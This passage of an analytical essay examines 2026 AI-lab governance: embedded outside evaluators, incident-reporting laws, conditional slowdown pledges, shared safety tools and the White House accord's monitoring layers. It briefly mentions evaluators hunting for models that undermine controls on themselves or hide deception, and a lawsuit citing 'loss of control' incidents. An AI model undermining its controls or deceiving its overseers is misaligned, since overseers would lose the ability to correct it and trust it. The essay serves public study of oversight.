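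Accenture is an awkward choice of evaluator because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. Accountants learned this from the collapse of Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from the company.

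The labs and evaluators then disagreed about who controls the reports. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts.

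On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro reports that assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the task (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

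Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo to protect its own security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but thought the company was retreating from a much stronger commitment.

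These limits matter because even skilled evaluators can't find flaws in work they never see. If they see 60% of a lab's relevant work and find 80% of the serious flaws in that part, they miss more than half of the serious flaws overall. The lab may also show them its tidier work, even unintentionally. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers of its reports should be able to tell whether it looked for a problem and found nothing, or couldn't look.

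Disclosure laws apply without an invitation. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also summarize for the office the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. New York's law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These requirements are close to what Clymer and colleagues wanted, although a state emergency office has less power than a national government to act on a warning.

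In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. But a court can order a company to hand over documents that an invited evaluator could only request.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A lab that won't slow down alone may agree to if its rivals do too. Suppose each of five labs carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and could halve it by slowing down. If one lab slows down alone, the total risk falls from 41% to 38%, and that lab falls behind. If all five slow down, the total risk falls to 23%, and their order in the race stays about the same.

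A project that plans to shut down its competitors can't easily make such a bargain. It has nothing to offer them, and they would be foolish to believe it. Saunders wants labs and governments to at least try negotiating, even if they expect it to fail, because they would lose little by trying compared with racing.

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Saunders, who worked at the company, called the clause mostly unrealistic.

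He doesn't explain why, but the wording suggests some reasons. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and a company in a close race will easily find fault with its competitor. The clause also suits a race with one clear leader. When the best labs are weeks apart, several could have a good chance of success within two years, and each could expect the others to stop. A more useful clause would name a neutral judge and a condition that only one lab could meet at a time.

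Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards avoids the problem of choosing a winner, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. Embedded evaluators could supply that evidence if they could compare labs. But Reuters reports that the labs have discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each evaluator could examine only one lab at a time. The labs could partly make up for this by having separate teams run the same checks and publish the results in the same form.

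A joint slowdown also has to survive mistakes. Suppose inspectors visit five labs every three months, and each inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest lab. If any accusation ends the agreement, it has only a 36% chance of lasting a year, even if nobody cheats. The labs therefore need time to investigate accusations, and milder responses than an immediate return to full speed.

### Sharing incidents and tools

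A rare warning sign may appear at one lab long before it appears at the others. If each of five labs has a 2% chance of noticing a given fault in any month, a lab working alone will take about 50 months on average to notice it. If all five share what they find, the average wait falls to about ten months. The project in the memo had little to gain from sharing, because it expected to be far ahead of everyone else and had to guard whatever it learned.

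Aviation shows how competitors can share such information. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removed the names, and published the lessons. Regulators usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it, which gives people a reason to report. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

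AI companies have started to cooperate on safety. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchange is private, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share. Anthropic has publicly released Petri, which uses AI agents to test another model in simulated conversations, and the British government's AI Security Institute has released its testing software, Inspect.

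A lab has more to lose by sharing an embarrassing incident than a useful tool. The lawsuit in California could make other companies more careful, but their lawyers may advise them to write less down. A legal duty to report serious incidents helps because a company can be punished for hiding one. For near misses, a confidential system like NASA's would probably bring in more reports. Neither would have been enough to catch the warning that OpenAI missed in May, which got lost inside the company.

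### Strengthening everyone else's defences

In Yudkowsky's plan, the first AGI couldn't defend the world against a superintelligence, so its operators had to prevent anyone from building one. A lab that leaves its rivals running has to take defence more seriously, although whether defence can work against a very capable AI is still disputed. Bowman includes defence because he thinks it very unlikely that every developer will keep its risks under control forever. He wants labs to work with governments on measures such as protecting power grids and other essential systems from hackers.

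The benefit of a lab warning its government depends largely on timing. Clymer and colleagues argue that the effectiveness of protective measures is limited by the time between that warning and the moment when reckless or malicious people get the same capability. If open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones, defenders have about four months to prepare after a lab discovers a new way to attack computers, but only about one if the lab spends three months deciding whether to tell anyone.

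Labs can already do some of this work. In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a dangerous flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on billions of devices. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Finding flaws is most useful when someone maintains the software and users install the updates. Hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that nobody has patched for years, and a lab that finds many flaws in it may help attackers more than defenders if the list leaks.

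Labs and officials also need to agree on how serious a discovery is. In December, the White House and the companies that had signed its AI accord discussed recent findings by AI developers that bear on cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages. They repeated the government's assessment that the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, but the meeting at least let labs and officials discuss it.

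A company may also use defence as an excuse for speed, arguing that it has to build a more dangerous model quickly to protect people from the next one. That argument is easier to accept if the company gives defenders the model before releasing it to customers and pays for some of the repairs.

### What the promises of 2026 require

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Labs would let in embedded evaluators, then the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and finally countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Neither man promised to limit the pace of progress, and by early December only the first step had produced signed agreements.

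On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results and enforce repairs. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the whole accord fits on one page.

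None of these layers requires a company to slow down, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

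In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters reports that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day in January. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but that is a weak test, because a company could pass it with an auditor who may read only what the company chooses.

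The government keeps some pressure on the companies in other ways. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. His new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from 4 October, until around the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored the terms might be deceiving its customers, so the accord could indirectly gain some legal force, though nobody has yet tested this in court.

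### Why a joint slowdown may fail

Sceptics can find plenty of evidence in the labs' conduct that autumn. Nine weeks after Altman promised employee-like access, OpenAI had a pilot in which it decides what several of the assessors may see. Reuters reported that Anthropic was negotiating for control over reports within a month of Amodei saying evaluators should publish freely. Neither company faced ruin at the time. Keeping a promise to hold back a profitable model would cost far more than hosting an inspector, and competition has already led Anthropic to drop one pledge to pause.

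Public attention had some effect. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, three days after the demands for strict control. Promises about access are fairly easy to check, since a disappointed evaluator can complain, but promises about the pace of research are harder because a lab can release fewer models while it builds better ones in private.

Competition law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a pact between labs to delay new models could look much like such an agreement. The pact may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept this as a reason to suppress competition.

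Labs have more freedom to exchange safety information than to agree on release dates, especially if they don't discuss prices or product plans. Each lab could also independently announce its conditions for slowing down, although regulators might suspect that matching announcements concealed an agreement. The clearest solution would be for Congress to permit such agreements under public supervision, or to set the same limits for every lab by law so that the labs don't need an agreement.

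Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman and vice-chair of the president's new force, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". His concern is reasonable. If thorough outside assessment costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Established labs could sincerely support a rule requiring such assessment and still benefit if it drove out smaller competitors. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by applying the rule only to developers of the most capable models.

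Having fewer labs would lower the total risk of catastrophe. If each lab has a 10% chance of causing one, the total risk is 27% with three labs and 41% with five. But a smaller group can more easily agree on prices as well as safety, and the public has fewer alternatives if one lab abuses its power. An agreement would be safer if evaluators and governments could attend the companies' meetings than if the companies negotiated it in private.

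The six companies that signed the accord also can't control how fast other developers progress. Even a slowdown of a fifth would erase the leading closed labs' four-month lead over the best open-weight models in about 20 months. After that, the labs would have to bring the developers of open-weight models, including Chinese companies, into the agreement or fall behind them.
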